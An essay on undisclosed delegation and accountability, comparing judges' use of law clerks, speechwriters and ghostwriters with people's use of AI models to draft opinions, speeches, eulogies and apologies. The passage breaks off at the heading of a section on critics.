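# Undisclosed delegation to assistants as a model for accountable AI assistance

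## What is undisclosed delegation, and who answers for the work?

Undisclosed delegation means giving part of a piece of work to a helper whom the finished work does not mention. Judges do it when they sign opinions that their law clerks drafted. Politicians do it with speechwriters, and ministers with civil servants. The person in charge takes the credit and answers for the result, and the public generally accepts this. People now give the same kinds of work to AI models, and they often defend doing so by comparing it to a judge's use of law clerks.

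In a well-documented case, a law clerk, Louis Lusky, wrote the first draft of what is now the most famous footnote in American constitutional law. It appears in Justice Harlan Fiske Stone's 1938 opinion for the United States Supreme Court, which upheld a federal ban on shipping "filled milk" (condensed milk with vegetable oil in place of the butterfat) between states. Stone wrote that judges should presume ordinary business regulation to be constitutional. In the fourth footnote, he suggested that the presumption might be weaker for laws that restrict the political process or single out unpopular minorities. *The Carolene Products Footnote and the Preferred Position of Individual Rights* (Linzer, 1995) retells the story from Lusky's account and the surviving drafts. Lusky, whose job was to read the printer's proofs, worked into the night, wrote the note, and nearly had it set in type before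 a fellow clerk talked him out of it. Stone struck out Lusky's opening sentence and kept most of the rest. Lusky then added the phrase for which the note is remembered, "discrete and insular minorities", but the published footnote does not mention him.

When Stone circulated the opinion, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the note troubled him. He questioned whether these cases called for a different test or whether the difference lay in the nature of the right. Stone replied the next day, conceding part of the point and explaining why he wanted a caveat. He also reworked the note, adding a new first paragraph and making the rest more tentative.

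Lusky drafted only a footnote, but many clerks draft much more. In some chambers, they write all or most of the opinions, according to *Law Clerks* (Dane, 2020), an essay by a law professor who once clerked at the Supreme Court.

Suppose Stone had given the proofs to an AI model instead, and the model had returned Lusky's exact words. Stone strikes the same sentence, signs, and answers Hughes's objection. The text, signature and correspondence are the same, and readers learn nothing about the model, just as they learned nothing about Lusky. Many people would still feel that something had changed. Quebec's courts have acted on a similar worry. A judge there used AI to write a judgment, and it cited cases that do not exist. Lee (2026) reports in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that the province's courts then adopted joint guidelines that let judges use AI to revise text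 they have already written, but not to draft their reasons.

### Principals and assistants

The *principal* is the person in whose name the work appears and who answers for it. The *assistant* is whoever does part of the work for the principal, whether a person or an AI system. Stone was the principal and Lusky the assistant. "Undisclosed" means only that the finished work doesn't show the assistant's part in it. Stone's chambers knew what Lusky had done, and nobody had to lie about it.

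The law of agency also uses the word "principal", but its phrase "undisclosed principal" means nearly the opposite of undisclosed delegation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an authoritative summary of American rules, defines agency as a relationship in which a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. According to the casebook note *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), a principal is undisclosed when the outside party does not know that the principal exists. For example, if someone signs a contract for a plot of land in her own name while secretly buying it for a developer, the seller knows about the helper but not the person in charge.

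The law responds by giving the outsider someone to pursue. The helper who signed is liable on the contract as if she were a party to it, unless the parties agreed otherwise. The developer cannot escape liability by citing private instructions that gave her less authority than an outsider would reasonably have assumed. In undisclosed delegation, the outsider already has someone to pursue, because the visible person is the one in charge. Anyone with a complaint about the milk case knew to take it to Stone and his colleagues. Outsiders did not know how the opinion came to be written, and whether they had any claim to know is a separate and harder question.

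In the Restatement, an agent is a person who consents to act for someone else, which rules out software. AI developers, however, use "agent" for a system that pursues a goal over many steps without asking permission at each one.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

"Stone was responsible for the footnote" is ambiguous. In the 1960s the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the main senses of "responsible", and Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapted his list for cases involving AI. They separate being a cause of something, having tasks or duties that come with a role, being open to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. For delegated work, it helps to divide the list slightly differently and ask who caused the result, who has to explain it, who deserves blame for it, and who has to pay for it or repair it. The answers to most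 of these questions depend on the duties of a role, and people questioned Stone because deciding the case was his job.

The four can fall on different people. Suppose that the footnote had cited a precedent that Lusky made up.

Both men would then have *caused* the error, Lusky by writing it and Stone by issuing it. Porter and colleagues count anything as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. This test is easy to meet. An AI model that invented the precedent would meet it, and so would the briefs that prompted the invention.

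*Having to explain* the error would fall on Stone. This is answerability, the duty to explain and defend the work to those entitled to ask. Hughes sent his objection to Stone, although Lusky could have told him more about where the wording came from. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that legal and moral philosophers have paid too much attention to blame, and that responsibility at its most basic is the ability to account for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. In his example, one man hits another, who falls against a third and knocks him over. The man in the middle helped to cause the fall, but he had no reasons for it, and unless he could have done something to prevent it, he has nothing to justify or excuse. Stone was able to explain the footnote, and his office also gave him a duty to explain it to the colleagues in whose name he was writing.

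That duty need not depend on fault. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that someone who sets an AI agent to work must answer for what it does even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. Their argument is about AI, but it suits Stone quite well, since he set the terms on which Lusky worked and could have looked up the citation.

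*Blame* does depend on fault, so it can fall on someone other than the person who answers for the work. If Lusky had invented a precedent, he would deserve blame for inventing it, and Stone for failing to check. If Lusky had forged the source so well that a careful judge would have missed it, Stone might deserve very little blame, but he would still have to explain the error. Judges sometimes try to take all the blame. In a footnote to a 1997 opinion, which Dane quotes, Judge Milton Shadur of Chicago thanked his clerk by name for an excellent draft. He added that he edited every draft word by word, so any errors were his sole responsibility and not the clerk's. This gracious statement settles who will answer for the opinion, but a careless clerk would still have deserved some blame.

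*Paying for or repairing* the damage is a separate responsibility, and the law often places it on someone who did nothing wrong. Under the Restatement, for example, an employer is liable for the wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. In the courts, much of the repair falls on people who had no part in the error. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes an appeals court that threw out a judge's injunction in October 2026 and reassigned the case, which leaves another judge and the litigants to repeat the work.

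If the AI model takes Lusky's place again, it is still a cause, and Stone still has to explain. But there is one fewer candidate to take the blame and make repairs. According to Porter and colleagues, an AI system can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, since no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. The share of blame that Lusky would have borne must then go to Stone, to the company that built the model, or to nobody.

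Ordinary people do not seem to divide responsibility this way. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports an experiment on bail decisions made with AI advice. Participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations more to humans than to AI systems, but assigned causation, blame and the duty to compensate about equally to both. The experiment tested one scenario, well before today's models, and participants gave neither side much of a duty to compensate. Still, if people are willing to blame a machine, the person who signed may face less pressure.

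### What readers know about the help

Readers can learn about an assistant through *disclosure of the practice*, where the public knows that principals of this kind use assistants, or through *disclosure in the document*, where the particular piece of work acknowledges an assistant's help and perhaps describes it. American presidents' speeches now have only the first. As Dane points out, the White House lists speechwriters by title and former speechwriters publish memoirs about the job, so nobody needs a credit at the end of the speech. George Washington's farewell address had neither kind of disclosure. Alexander Hamilton drafted it, and the question of authorship wasn't fully settled for about fifty years. Judge Shadur's thanks to his clerk were disclosure in the document. He gave such thanks in a tiny fraction of some 11,000 opinions, yet almost all the examples that Dane could find were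 his.

Clerks' drafting is close to an *open secret*, a practice that many people know about but few acknowledge in particular cases. Former clerks tend to say that they "worked on" a case. By his own account, Dane once wrote in a draft tribute to Justice William Brennan that the clerks usually drafted the justice's opinions. The published version omitted the sentence, and he did not make the point in print until his essay on the subject, some twenty years after the draft. Legislators, by contrast, openly leave the drafting of statutes to staff and specialist lawyers, and no one is embarrassed by it.

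An open secret is also known to some people and not others. A lawyer who reads an opinion can take the clerk's role into account, while the person who lost the case may not know there was a clerk.

AI help in legal work may be heading the same way. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at a firm for the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Figures like these make the practice public, but a judge can't tell from them whether AI was used on a particular brief.

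The principal's name on the work can imply *endorsement* or *origination*. A principal endorses the content by adopting it as their own position or decision, and originates it by personally producing the reasoning or the words. Stone endorsed the whole footnote but originated only some of it.

Whether origination or endorsement matters depends on what the reader wants to know, as the footnote's later history shows. Lusky later published two books arguing that the Court had misused the note as a licence for judicial activism. Linzer thinks Lusky's reading is too narrow, and cites Stone's letter to Hughes and what Stone and the other justices wrote about the note in its early years. Lusky's view as the drafter deserves consideration, but he has no special authority over the note's legal meaning, because the Court's endorsement gave it force. A biographer who wanted to know how Stone thought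 would instead have to ask who originated the words.

A person can also endorse work after contributing little to it. Dane reports that some judges edit their clerks' drafts intensely and others barely at all, and the signature looks the same either way.

### Why the comparison is with staff

Judges aren't expected to acknowledge a spelling checker, which corrects words they have already chosen and doesn't affect what the opinion argues. By contrast, AI models as of late 2026 can take a question, search for the relevant sources, work out an argument and return a complete draft. They can also act on a person's behalf. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts her messages, writes routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Approving each step herself would use up the time she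 hoped to save. In software, AI agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Work on that scale involves many choices about what to argue and what to leave out, and the principal may never learn that there was a choice to make. A judge working from a clerk's draft is in the same position, which is why people who defend AI help compare it to a clerk's. But the comparison has limits. Baum and colleagues observe that a manager can rely on a subordinate's training and unspoken knowledge of the organisation, and can ask whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he does not. A principal can't reliably do any of this with an AI agent, so Baum and colleagues recommend writing down in advance the aims and limits that a good employee would have absorbed.

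When may someone put their name on work that an unnamed assistant did, and still properly answer for it? Do the conditions that make this acceptable with a human assistant also hold with an AI system?

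## When does an unnamed writer mislead the audience?

Readers who see a person's name on a text may infer that she endorses it, that she wrote it, that she believes or feels what it expresses, and that she has the skill it displays. If a ghostwriter wrote the text, the inference about who wrote it is false, but the others may still be true. Whether the audience can fairly complain depends on which inference it relied on.

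Suppose a company's press office writes a letter recalling a faulty heater, and the chief executive signs it. Customers want to know whether the company stands behind the recall, and it does, so they have no reason to complain. If she later sends the same letter to a newspaper as a sample of her writing, the editor who hires her does have a reason to complain, because she didn't write it.

One of these inferences can also be true while another is false. A minister can endorse a policy in public after arguing against it in cabinet, and a widower can sincerely mean the verse on a printed card that he chose from a rack. Ghostwriting can therefore be harmless in one setting and misconduct in another, which is partly why medical journals object to it while political audiences accept it.

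### Who is speaking in a speech?

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman split the speaker into three roles. The *animator* physically produces the sound. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. Goffman was writing about talk in general, but these roles suit political speeches well. In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three, so nobody needs to tell them apart.

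When an American president delivers a prepared speech, the president is animator and principal, and a speechwriter is the author of much of the text. An interpreter who translates the speech live is another animator, voicing words that someone else wrote and that commit the president. Goffman mentions this case and also points out that a principal speaks in some capacity, often as part of a "we". A president who announces sanctions is speaking for a government, and listeners can learn what the government will do equally well whoever wrote the words.

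In Goffman's terms, an author chooses both the sentiments and the words, and speechwriting is much easier to defend if the speaker still chooses the sentiments. Speechwriters are coy about how the work is divided. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, a linguist's study of speechwriting, retells a friend's story about Ted Sorensen, who wrote for John F. Kennedy. Someone asked Sorensen whether he had written "ask not what your country can do for you". He hesitated and replied, "Ask not." The audience laughed, presumably because it had already guessed the answer. Claiming a line outright is riskier, and according to the same book, George W. Bush's speechwriter David Frum supposedly lost his job for claiming "axis of evil".

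### Bormann's objection

Ernest Bormann made the classic case against ghostwritten speeches in 1961. As Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024) recounts in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, he called the practice deceitful and akin to plagiarism, and argued that a ghostwritten speech does not represent the speaker's "honest, independent ability and achievement". The worry is that listeners hear a well-built argument and conclude that the speaker can build one. This has some force in politics, because voters choose leaders partly on how well they seem to think.

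Defenders reply that audiences know the convention. A listener who knows that presidents employ speechwriters doesn't conclude that the president composed the speech, so she has no false belief about who wrote it. Defenders also tend to say that leaders are too busy to write and that hiring a writer is like hiring an accountant, but both arguments are weak without the appeal to convention. Being busy explains why a speaker wants help, but not why listeners shouldn't be told about it. Accounts also differ from speeches because people don't read them to learn what the client thinks.

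Świątczak-Wasilewska surveyed twenty speechwriters, most of whom worked for governments or businesses, and most rejected Bormann's objection. One who wrote for a British prime minister called it "ridiculous". But she found her respondents through speechwriters' conferences, and speechwriters are not the best source on what listeners believe. A survey of listeners would be better evidence of how much audiences know.

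But she also cites an older observation that most speeches would suffer badly if speakers ended by thanking their speechwriters. That is odd if audiences already know about speechwriters and don't mind. Perhaps the thanks would just break the mood, as an actor would by naming the playwright mid-scene. Or perhaps listeners know about speechwriters in general, but forget about them while listening and credit the speaker with the eloquence. To the extent that listeners do forget, Bormann was right, and disclosing the practice doesn't fully answer him.

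Washington's farewell address, with Hamilton's hidden part in it, is a harder case for the defenders than any modern speech. Presidents in 1796 had no officially titled speechwriters, so readers were entitled to think that Washington had composed it himself, and they were wrong. Still, most of them presumably wanted to know the departing president's advice to the country, and he had adopted this advice as his own. Readers who admired the prose as a sign of Washington's talent had more reason to feel cheated.

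The White House has since gradually made the practice public. Judson Welliver, who worked for Warren Harding in the 1920s, was the first staff member whose main job was writing a president's speeches. Emmet Hughes was the first to hold the title of speechwriter, under Dwight Eisenhower, and Richard Nixon set up the first speechwriting office in 1969. It's hard to argue that a modern president deceives the public about having help.

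Making speechwriting a separate profession created a different problem. Sorensen was one of Kennedy's senior advisers as well as his writer. Since Lyndon Johnson's presidency, according to research that Świątczak-Wasilewska cites, speechwriters have often had weak links to the president and to policymaking. A president who reads out a text by someone he rarely meets may be committing himself to positions he has hardly considered. Even listeners who know about speechwriters can wrongly assume that he has thought those positions through, because they rely on his endorsement.

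### What speechwriters expect of each other and of speakers

The profession's own rules deal mostly with endorsement and truth. The Professional Speechwriters Association's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* opens by acknowledging that speechwriting "is and always will be ethically fraught". Under its seven rules, speechwriters never plagiarise, and they take responsibility for their sources, which now include AI. They confront a client who wants to include false or misleading material, and they serve the listeners as well as the speaker. They share their sources and keep the client's affairs confidential to the extent the client expects. But no rule requires anyone to tell the listeners who wrote the speech. The association has also adopted a guide for speakers, announced in *Speechwriting, to code* (2019), because writers were struggling with clients who had odd ideas about how the work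 is done.

The surveyed writers described good practice as demanding for the speaker. A writer for the Swedish prime minister said that after hours and hours of dialogue, he knew what the prime minister wanted to say and how. The writer for Cambridge University's vice-chancellor said nobody should deliver a speech they do not entirely endorse. Respondents saw an ethical problem when the writer and speaker barely work together, or when a lobbyist or sponsor supplies the text. In the lobbyist's case, listeners assume the position is the speaker's own independent view, when it may not be.

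The writer, on the other hand, doesn't have to believe what the speech says. One respondent, an atheist, wrote a speech that ended with the speaker invoking God and saw nothing wrong with it, since the thoughts were the speaker's. A writer for a Dutch prime minister said he had written against his own convictions "a million times". This follows from Goffman's scheme, in which the words commit the principal but not necessarily the author. Some American business speechwriters wouldn't write for certain clients, such as tobacco companies, but they were worried about the harm the speech might do, not about deceiving the audience over who wrote it.

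Speechwriters also work hard to sound like the speaker. The old rhetorical term for this is *ethopoeia*, or character-making. The writer studies how the speaker talks and looks for words and jokes that only that person would use. The surveyed writers consider this a form of honesty because it presents the speaker accurately. Bormann could reply that the better they do it, the more likely listeners are to assume the speaker wrote the speech. Both points seem right, and which one matters again depends on what the listener wants to learn from the speech.

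### Memoirs and student essays

Readers of a memoir want to know what happened to its subject and how it felt. Many will forgive a ghostwriter for supplying the sentences. Anderson (2026), in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?*, explains that publishers usually name the ghostwriter somewhere, often as a friend or consultant in the acknowledgements. Whoopi Goldberg was more open, telling readers in the last chapter of her ghostwritten book that she had meant to write it herself and couldn't quite manage it.

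A memoir's author is also its main witness, so endorsement counts for more than it does in a speech. Kristi Noem, a former US secretary of homeland security, blamed her ghostwriter when her memoir wrongly indicated that she had met the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. This is a weak excuse, because she knew better than anyone whom she had met. The physician David Agus blamed his ghostwriter for plagiarised passages in his popular science books. His excuse was somewhat better, since a careful reader can miss a copied paragraph. But his readers had only his word that the books were his, and he still had to answer for them.

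For some works, audiences care mostly about skill. When the actor Millie Bobby Brown published a novel in 2023, one critic on social media argued that the cover should have carried the name of the ghostwriter, who "actually wrote the book". Anderson also describes a late nineteenth-century sculptor who went to court to rebut a claim that his assistant had finished the works he took credit for. The judge held that an artist could honestly use some mechanical help but that beyond a certain point it became dishonest, and he then made the sculptor model a bust on the spot.

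An unnamed writer misleads the audience most clearly when a student hands in an essay that someone else wrote. A teacher sets an essay on *Hamlet* to see whether the student can form an opinion and argue for it, not to learn what that opinion is. A student who buys an essay therefore misleads her, even after reading it closely and agreeing with every line. The University of Southern California forbids students to present content by others, including generative AI, as their own. Anderson reports that most educators are more comfortable with students using ChatGPT to edit an essay than to write all of it. That preference fits the purpose of the assignment, because an edited essay still shows much of what the student can do.

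Convention doesn't justify using an unnamed writer when the work is meant to show the named author's ability. If everybody knew that students routinely handed in other people's essays, no teacher would be deceived, but the essays would be worthless as evidence of what the students could do.

### Apologies and eulogies

The recipient of an apology mainly wants to know whether the other person is sorry. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), which draws on online discussions of the practice, reports that many people who use AI for such messages say the feeling is their own and the AI supplies only the wording. Some recipients reject this distinction. One asked, "Couldn't he have put even a LITTLE soul into the apology?"

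Who writes an apology can matter even when the sender is sorry. An apology that took an evening to write is better evidence of remorse than one that took ten seconds to request, because it is harder to fake. Writing the apology himself may also require the sender to work out what he did wrong. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of people writing expressions of gratitude with AI support, one participant noticed getting less involved as the writing went on, until "it just felt like I was completely relying on the ai". Only 8% of participants raised concerns about authenticity and voice, though others may have had concerns they didn't mention.

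Recipients don't always mind that someone used AI. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) took it as a sign of effort. One was close to tears when she learned that her mother had asked an AI model how to communicate with her. All the interviewees had used AI for this kind of advice, which probably made them more sympathetic than most people. The mother had asked for advice, which is different from sending an apology that the model wrote.

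Sahebi and Montefiore (2026) discuss a similar case in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*. At your mother's funeral, her old friend gives a moving eulogy, and you later discover that AI wrote all of it. They compare this with a colleague who lets AI tidy up his meeting notes and accepts a compliment on their clarity. To identify what is false in each case, they use the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between deceiving people about the outside world and deceiving them about one's own feelings or abilities. The colleague may well be able to write clear notes, but these notes don't show that he can. Likewise, you may be right that the friend loved your mother, but you are wrong to believe that the eulogy demonstrates it. By presenting the eulogy as her own, the friend implied that she had written it as well as endorsed it.

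Sahebi and Montefiore conclude that staying silent is deceptive and morally objectionable in both cases, but that the deception about the notes is too trivial to require disclosure. Even silence about the eulogy might be permissible, all things considered, if the friend was too grief-stricken to write anything in time. They think people should generally disclose AI help when it isn't trivial, and that what counts as trivial depends on the norms of each social practice.

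The argument is right about the eulogy, but "deceptive" seems too strong for the notes. Sahebi and Montefiore define deception roughly as trying to get someone to believe what you know to be false, and a man who says nothing about his notes may not be trying to make anyone believe anything. It also matters how the friend used the AI. If she had spent an hour giving it stories about your mother, then cut the parts that rang false, the eulogy would be decent evidence of her affection. The argument doesn't depend on the writer being a machine, since a eulogy from a hired human writer would be misleading in the same way.

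The convention may differ. People know that presidents have speechwriters, but few expect a friend to hire someone to write a eulogy, and they don't yet seem to expect her to use AI. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* reports that people usually don't suspect AI unless it is obvious. While that remains true, someone who sends an AI-written apology can't defend it by saying that the recipient knew how apologies get written. If suspicion becomes general, that defence will become stronger, but apologies will lose some of their value as evidence, much as essays would.

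### The Vanderbilt message

In February 2023, after a shooting at Michigan State University killed three students and injured five, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about looking after one another and creating an inclusive campus. Three people signed the email, and a note in small type near the end read, "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023". Korn (2023) quotes the note in *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to write mass-shooting email*.

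The students were furious. Laith Kayat, whose sister attended Michigan State, saw a "sick and twisted irony" in administrators having a computer write about community because they couldn't be bothered to reflect themselves, according to CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting*. Another student felt that the university had written out of obligation rather than care, the South China Morning Post reported in *ChatGPT's use in condolence email after Michigan State University shooting angers students*.

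These complaints are about sincerity and composition. The office's endorsement of the email was never in doubt. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* quotes the associate dean's apology, in which she maintained that her office still believed in the email's message of inclusivity. The office had also disclosed its use of ChatGPT in a note. If the office had left out the note, students would probably have taken the email for bland official writing and assumed that somebody had at least thought about the deaths. The note made them angry by correcting that assumption.

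The email's critics might not have objected to a message written by a press officer. Universities speak as institutions, and few people imagine that a dean writes every condolence herself. A press officer would also have had to reflect on the shooting to write about it. But Kayat wanted the administrators to do the reflecting, and a press officer's draft would not have satisfied him on that point either. The incident can't settle the question because the email had other faults. It was generic, referred to "shootings" when there had been only one, and had skipped the college's usual layers of review. The college's dean, who had not seen it before it went out, regretted that it had missed the need for "personal connection and empathy".

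### Do people credit an AI as they would a human ghostwriter?

The Vanderbilt office named its AI, but early evidence suggested that many people would not. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in 2022 with 126 participants in total, using GPT-3, which is now long out of date.

In the first experiment, 30 people produced postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and posted them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard unaided, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose one from three AI versions, and was given one finished AI text. Half of them got text from a model trained on their own writing, and the rest only believed they did. Participants then rated whom each text should belong to on a scale from "me" to "AI". They leaned towards the AI for all the AI-written postcards, and the personal training made no detectable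 difference. Yet when they filled in the author's name on the website, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI. Draxler and colleagues named this gap the AI ghostwriter effect.

In their second experiment, Draxler and colleagues told 96 people that one postcard came from an AI and another from a human ghostwriter called Sasha. In fact, GPT-3 had written both. This time participants chose the author from a list, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. The researchers report the difference as highly significant, with a test statistic of 31.92, but these counts can't produce that value. The test they name compares each person's two choices, and when the totals differ by only eight, the statistic can be at most 8. The evidence that people are less likely to credit an AI than a human is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

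Changing the form made a much bigger difference. Fewer than a quarter of participants mentioned the AI when they faced an empty box, and about three quarters did when "AI" was one of the options. The experiments differed in other ways too, but many people seem to leave out an AI because nobody asks about it. The participants also had little at stake, since they were telling an unspecified friend about a trip they had not taken.

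The second experiment repeated the basic finding in a larger group. Later researchers have mostly built on it with different tools and tasks. Several participants in *TombWriter* (2026), a study of fiction writing with AI, felt that the text was theirs even though it didn't sound like them. Writers can apparently feel that they own a text without recognizing their voice in it. The postcard studies had not separated ownership from voice.

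Draxler and colleagues also asked whether labeling such texts should be compulsory. In the second experiment, 63 of the 96 participants thought so for human help and 59 for AI help, but some of their reasons differed. People who wanted to credit Sasha mentioned fairness to her as the writer, citing her intellectual property and her feelings ("we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?"). Those who wanted to credit the AI more often mentioned transparency and what the reader ought to know. A human ghostwriter can waive her own claim to credit, as speechwriters do as part of the job, but not the reader's claim to disclosure. When the help comes from an AI, the reader's claim may be the only one.

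## How can a judge answer for an opinion that a clerk drafted?

Law clerks, like speechwriters, give up credit for their drafts, but a judicial opinion matters more than most speeches because it gives the losing side the reasons it lost and later courts may have to follow it. Even when a clerk not long out of law school wrote those reasons, the judge must be able to defend them as her own. Her ability to do so depends mostly on what happened in her chambers, the small office she shares with her clerks.

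### From the briefs to the signature

An appeal over a broken contract might go to three federal appeals judges. A clerk for each judge reads the lawyers' briefs and the trial record, then writes a *bench memo* with the arguments and, often, a suggested outcome. The judge reads the memo, discusses the case with the clerk and hears the lawyers argue. The three judges then vote provisionally in private, and one judge in the majority takes on the job of preparing the opinion.

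The judge tells her clerk who wins and roughly why, and the clerk writes a draft. She edits it, sometimes over several rounds, and sends it to the other two judges on the panel, who can agree, ask for changes or write separately. The court then releases the opinion under her name.

For *The Management of Staff by Federal Court of Appeals Judges* (2016), Gulati and Posner, who was then a federal appeals judge himself, interviewed 75 federal appeals judges about how they run their chambers. They called a judge who works from a clerk's draft an "editing judge", which they described as the standard model. An "authoring judge" writes the draft and has the clerks criticise it, while a "delegating judge" hands over more of the work. In *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), Lat defends the delegating judge, whom he likens to a chief executive.

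*Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts* (Milner, 2025) reports that someone other than the judge drafts most of the opinions that American state and federal courts now issue. The drafter is sometimes a staff attorney, who works for the whole court and may be much less familiar to the signing judge than her own clerks.

Supreme Court clerks also help choose which cases the Court hears. The Court receives 8,000 or more petitions a year, and seven of the nine justices pool their clerks, so one clerk's memo on a petition serves all seven (Shieh, Szmer and Bird, 2025, *When the Courtiers Return to the Marble Palace*). The Court rarely gives reasons for turning a case down, so the petitioner can't tell whether the memo described the case fairly.

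Practice varies widely, even within one court. Justice John Paul Stevens had a reputation for writing his own first drafts. *Judicial Ghostwriting* (Rosenthal and Yoon, 2011) reports that Chief Justice William Rehnquist confirmed that his clerks wrote the first draft in almost every case and that some drafts were issued largely unchanged.

In a 1992 opinion that Dane quotes, Judge Shadur, the Chicago judge who thanked his clerks by name, wrote that he reworked every clerk's draft word by word and read every authority his opinions cited. This kind of review is unusually demanding. A judge who does it can explain any line of the opinion and would catch an invented precedent when he looked it up. But this is Shadur's own account, and he averaged more than one opinion every working day over his 37 years as a judge, so many must have been short. Few judges could keep to his rule if more of their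 opinions were long, and nobody outside chambers could tell if they stopped.

### What keeps clerks in check

Clerks have good reasons to be careful and loyal. Judges choose their own clerks and can dismiss them. Most Supreme Court clerks stay for one year, then start careers in which the justice's good opinion is valuable. Shieh and colleagues report that law firms pay former Supreme Court clerks signing bonuses of $500,000.

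Dane cites the legal scholar David Law, who found that the clerks at Japan's Supreme Court are distinguished mid-career judges. They serve the court as a whole for several years, and often agree on their views among themselves before presenting them to the justices. Law concluded that they are more influential and more independent of the justices than American clerks. They are surely better lawyers than recent graduates, but a justice would find it harder to overrule them.

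In the lower federal courts, clerks must also follow the Code of Conduct for Judicial Employees. It forbids them to disclose confidential information, even after they leave, or to work on a case in which they have a personal bias or financial interest. The Supreme Court has its own rules for its staff.

Confidentiality lets a judge try out a bad argument on a clerk without it becoming public, but it doesn't always hold. In *"The Lowest Form of Animal Life"?*, a review of two books about the Supreme Court, Garrow recalls that John Frank, who had clerked for Justice Hugo Black, complained in 1980 about how much former clerks had told the journalist Bob Woodward. When confidentiality does hold, it protects the judge as well as the deliberations, because a clerk who knows that the judge signs drafts without reading them can't easily say so.

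Outsiders can more easily check the result. A lawyer who finds that an opinion misreads a contract can point out the error on appeal, whether the judge or the clerk made it. This only works if the court gives reasons and a higher court will hear the case. Milner found that nine states let their intermediate appeals courts decide cases without writing anything, although these are the only appeals courts most state-court litigants will ever reach. Nobody can appeal from the Supreme Court. There, the other justices are the main check on an opinion before its release, as when Hughes questioned Stone's footnote.

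None of these restraints requires a judge to write anything herself. Many lawyers nevertheless think she should.

### Dane's puzzle

When asked why people respected the Supreme Court, Justice Louis Brandeis, who sat on it from 1916 to 1939, reportedly replied, "Because we do our own work." Judges still admire colleagues who do their own work. Dane once had dinner with a senior English judge who was proud that she and her colleagues did.

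Dane finds this attitude odd when he compares judges with other government officials. People who worry about clerks often say that the Constitution gives judicial power to judges, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Justice Thurgood Marshall used to remind his clerks that Lyndon Johnson had nominated him and not them. But the Constitution "vests" executive power in the president in the same terms, and the executive branch employs about four million people, of whom the Senate confirms roughly 1,600. It also vests legislative power in Congress, whose members have staff draft statutes. Nobody thinks presidents or legislators should do all their own work.

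Dane thinks presidents are easier to distinguish from judges than members of Congress are. When the Constitution gives power to "a President", the word refers partly to a whole organisation headed by one person. Members of Congress, like judges, hold their offices personally and produce formal legal texts. Dane tentatively offers two explanations for how they differ from judges.

One difference between legislators and judges is expertise. A legislator needn't be a lawyer, so it makes sense for her to hire people who know how to draft a statute. A judge is a lawyer, as is her clerk, so she has less obvious reason to delegate the writing.

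This explains why people might suspect a judge of laziness, but it is a weak argument against letting clerks draft. The judge's expertise also makes her a better reviewer. She can see when a clerk has stretched a precedent, while a legislator without legal training may not notice that a misplaced comma has changed the tax code. If people are worried about whether the person in charge can answer for the text, they should worry less about judges than about legislators.

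Dane's other explanation is that an opinion is a different kind of text from a statute. On the usual view, legislatures exercise political will and courts exercise legal reason. A statute puts into effect a choice that legislators have already made, but an opinion is itself the judge's reasoning, so a clerk who drafts it may be reasoning for her. Dozens of clerks may do this over a judge's career, so a body of opinions that seems to come from one mind may come from many.

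Dane doubts that the contrast is so neat. Legislatures also search for the right rule, and what they have willed depends on the exact words of the statute. Judges are often creative. An opinion may also justify or reconstruct reasoning that the judge did before the clerk began drafting. Dane concludes that the answer depends on how a given chambers divides the work and on how much of a judge's reasoning lies in the opinion itself. He rejects both the view that opinions are mere ornament and the view that every phrase is part of the reasoning. He leaves open whether a judge who drafts little can still direct how her thinking develops over her career.

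The explanation based on reasoning is the better one, because people often discover problems with an argument only when they try to write it down. Milner draws on psychological research on writing and on work by the legal scholar Chad Oldfather, who suggests that writing out a justification sometimes changes the result and more often changes the grounds for it. In the contract case, the judge may tell her clerk that the company wins because the deadline had passed. While drafting, the clerk may find that this argument contradicts an earlier case and switch to a different one under which the company still wins. If the clerk tells the judge about the problem, she can think it through, but otherwise she may sign a fluent opinion without learning that her own reason failed.

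Milner doesn't conclude that judges must do the writing. Clerks presumably get the same benefits from it, and a career clerk may have written far more opinions than a newly appointed judge. It may be enough that somebody writes the decision carefully. She also says there is too little evidence to tell whether clerks' drafting makes decisions better or worse. But a clerk's clearer thinking helps the judge answer for the opinion only if the clerk shares it with the judge.

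### The critics

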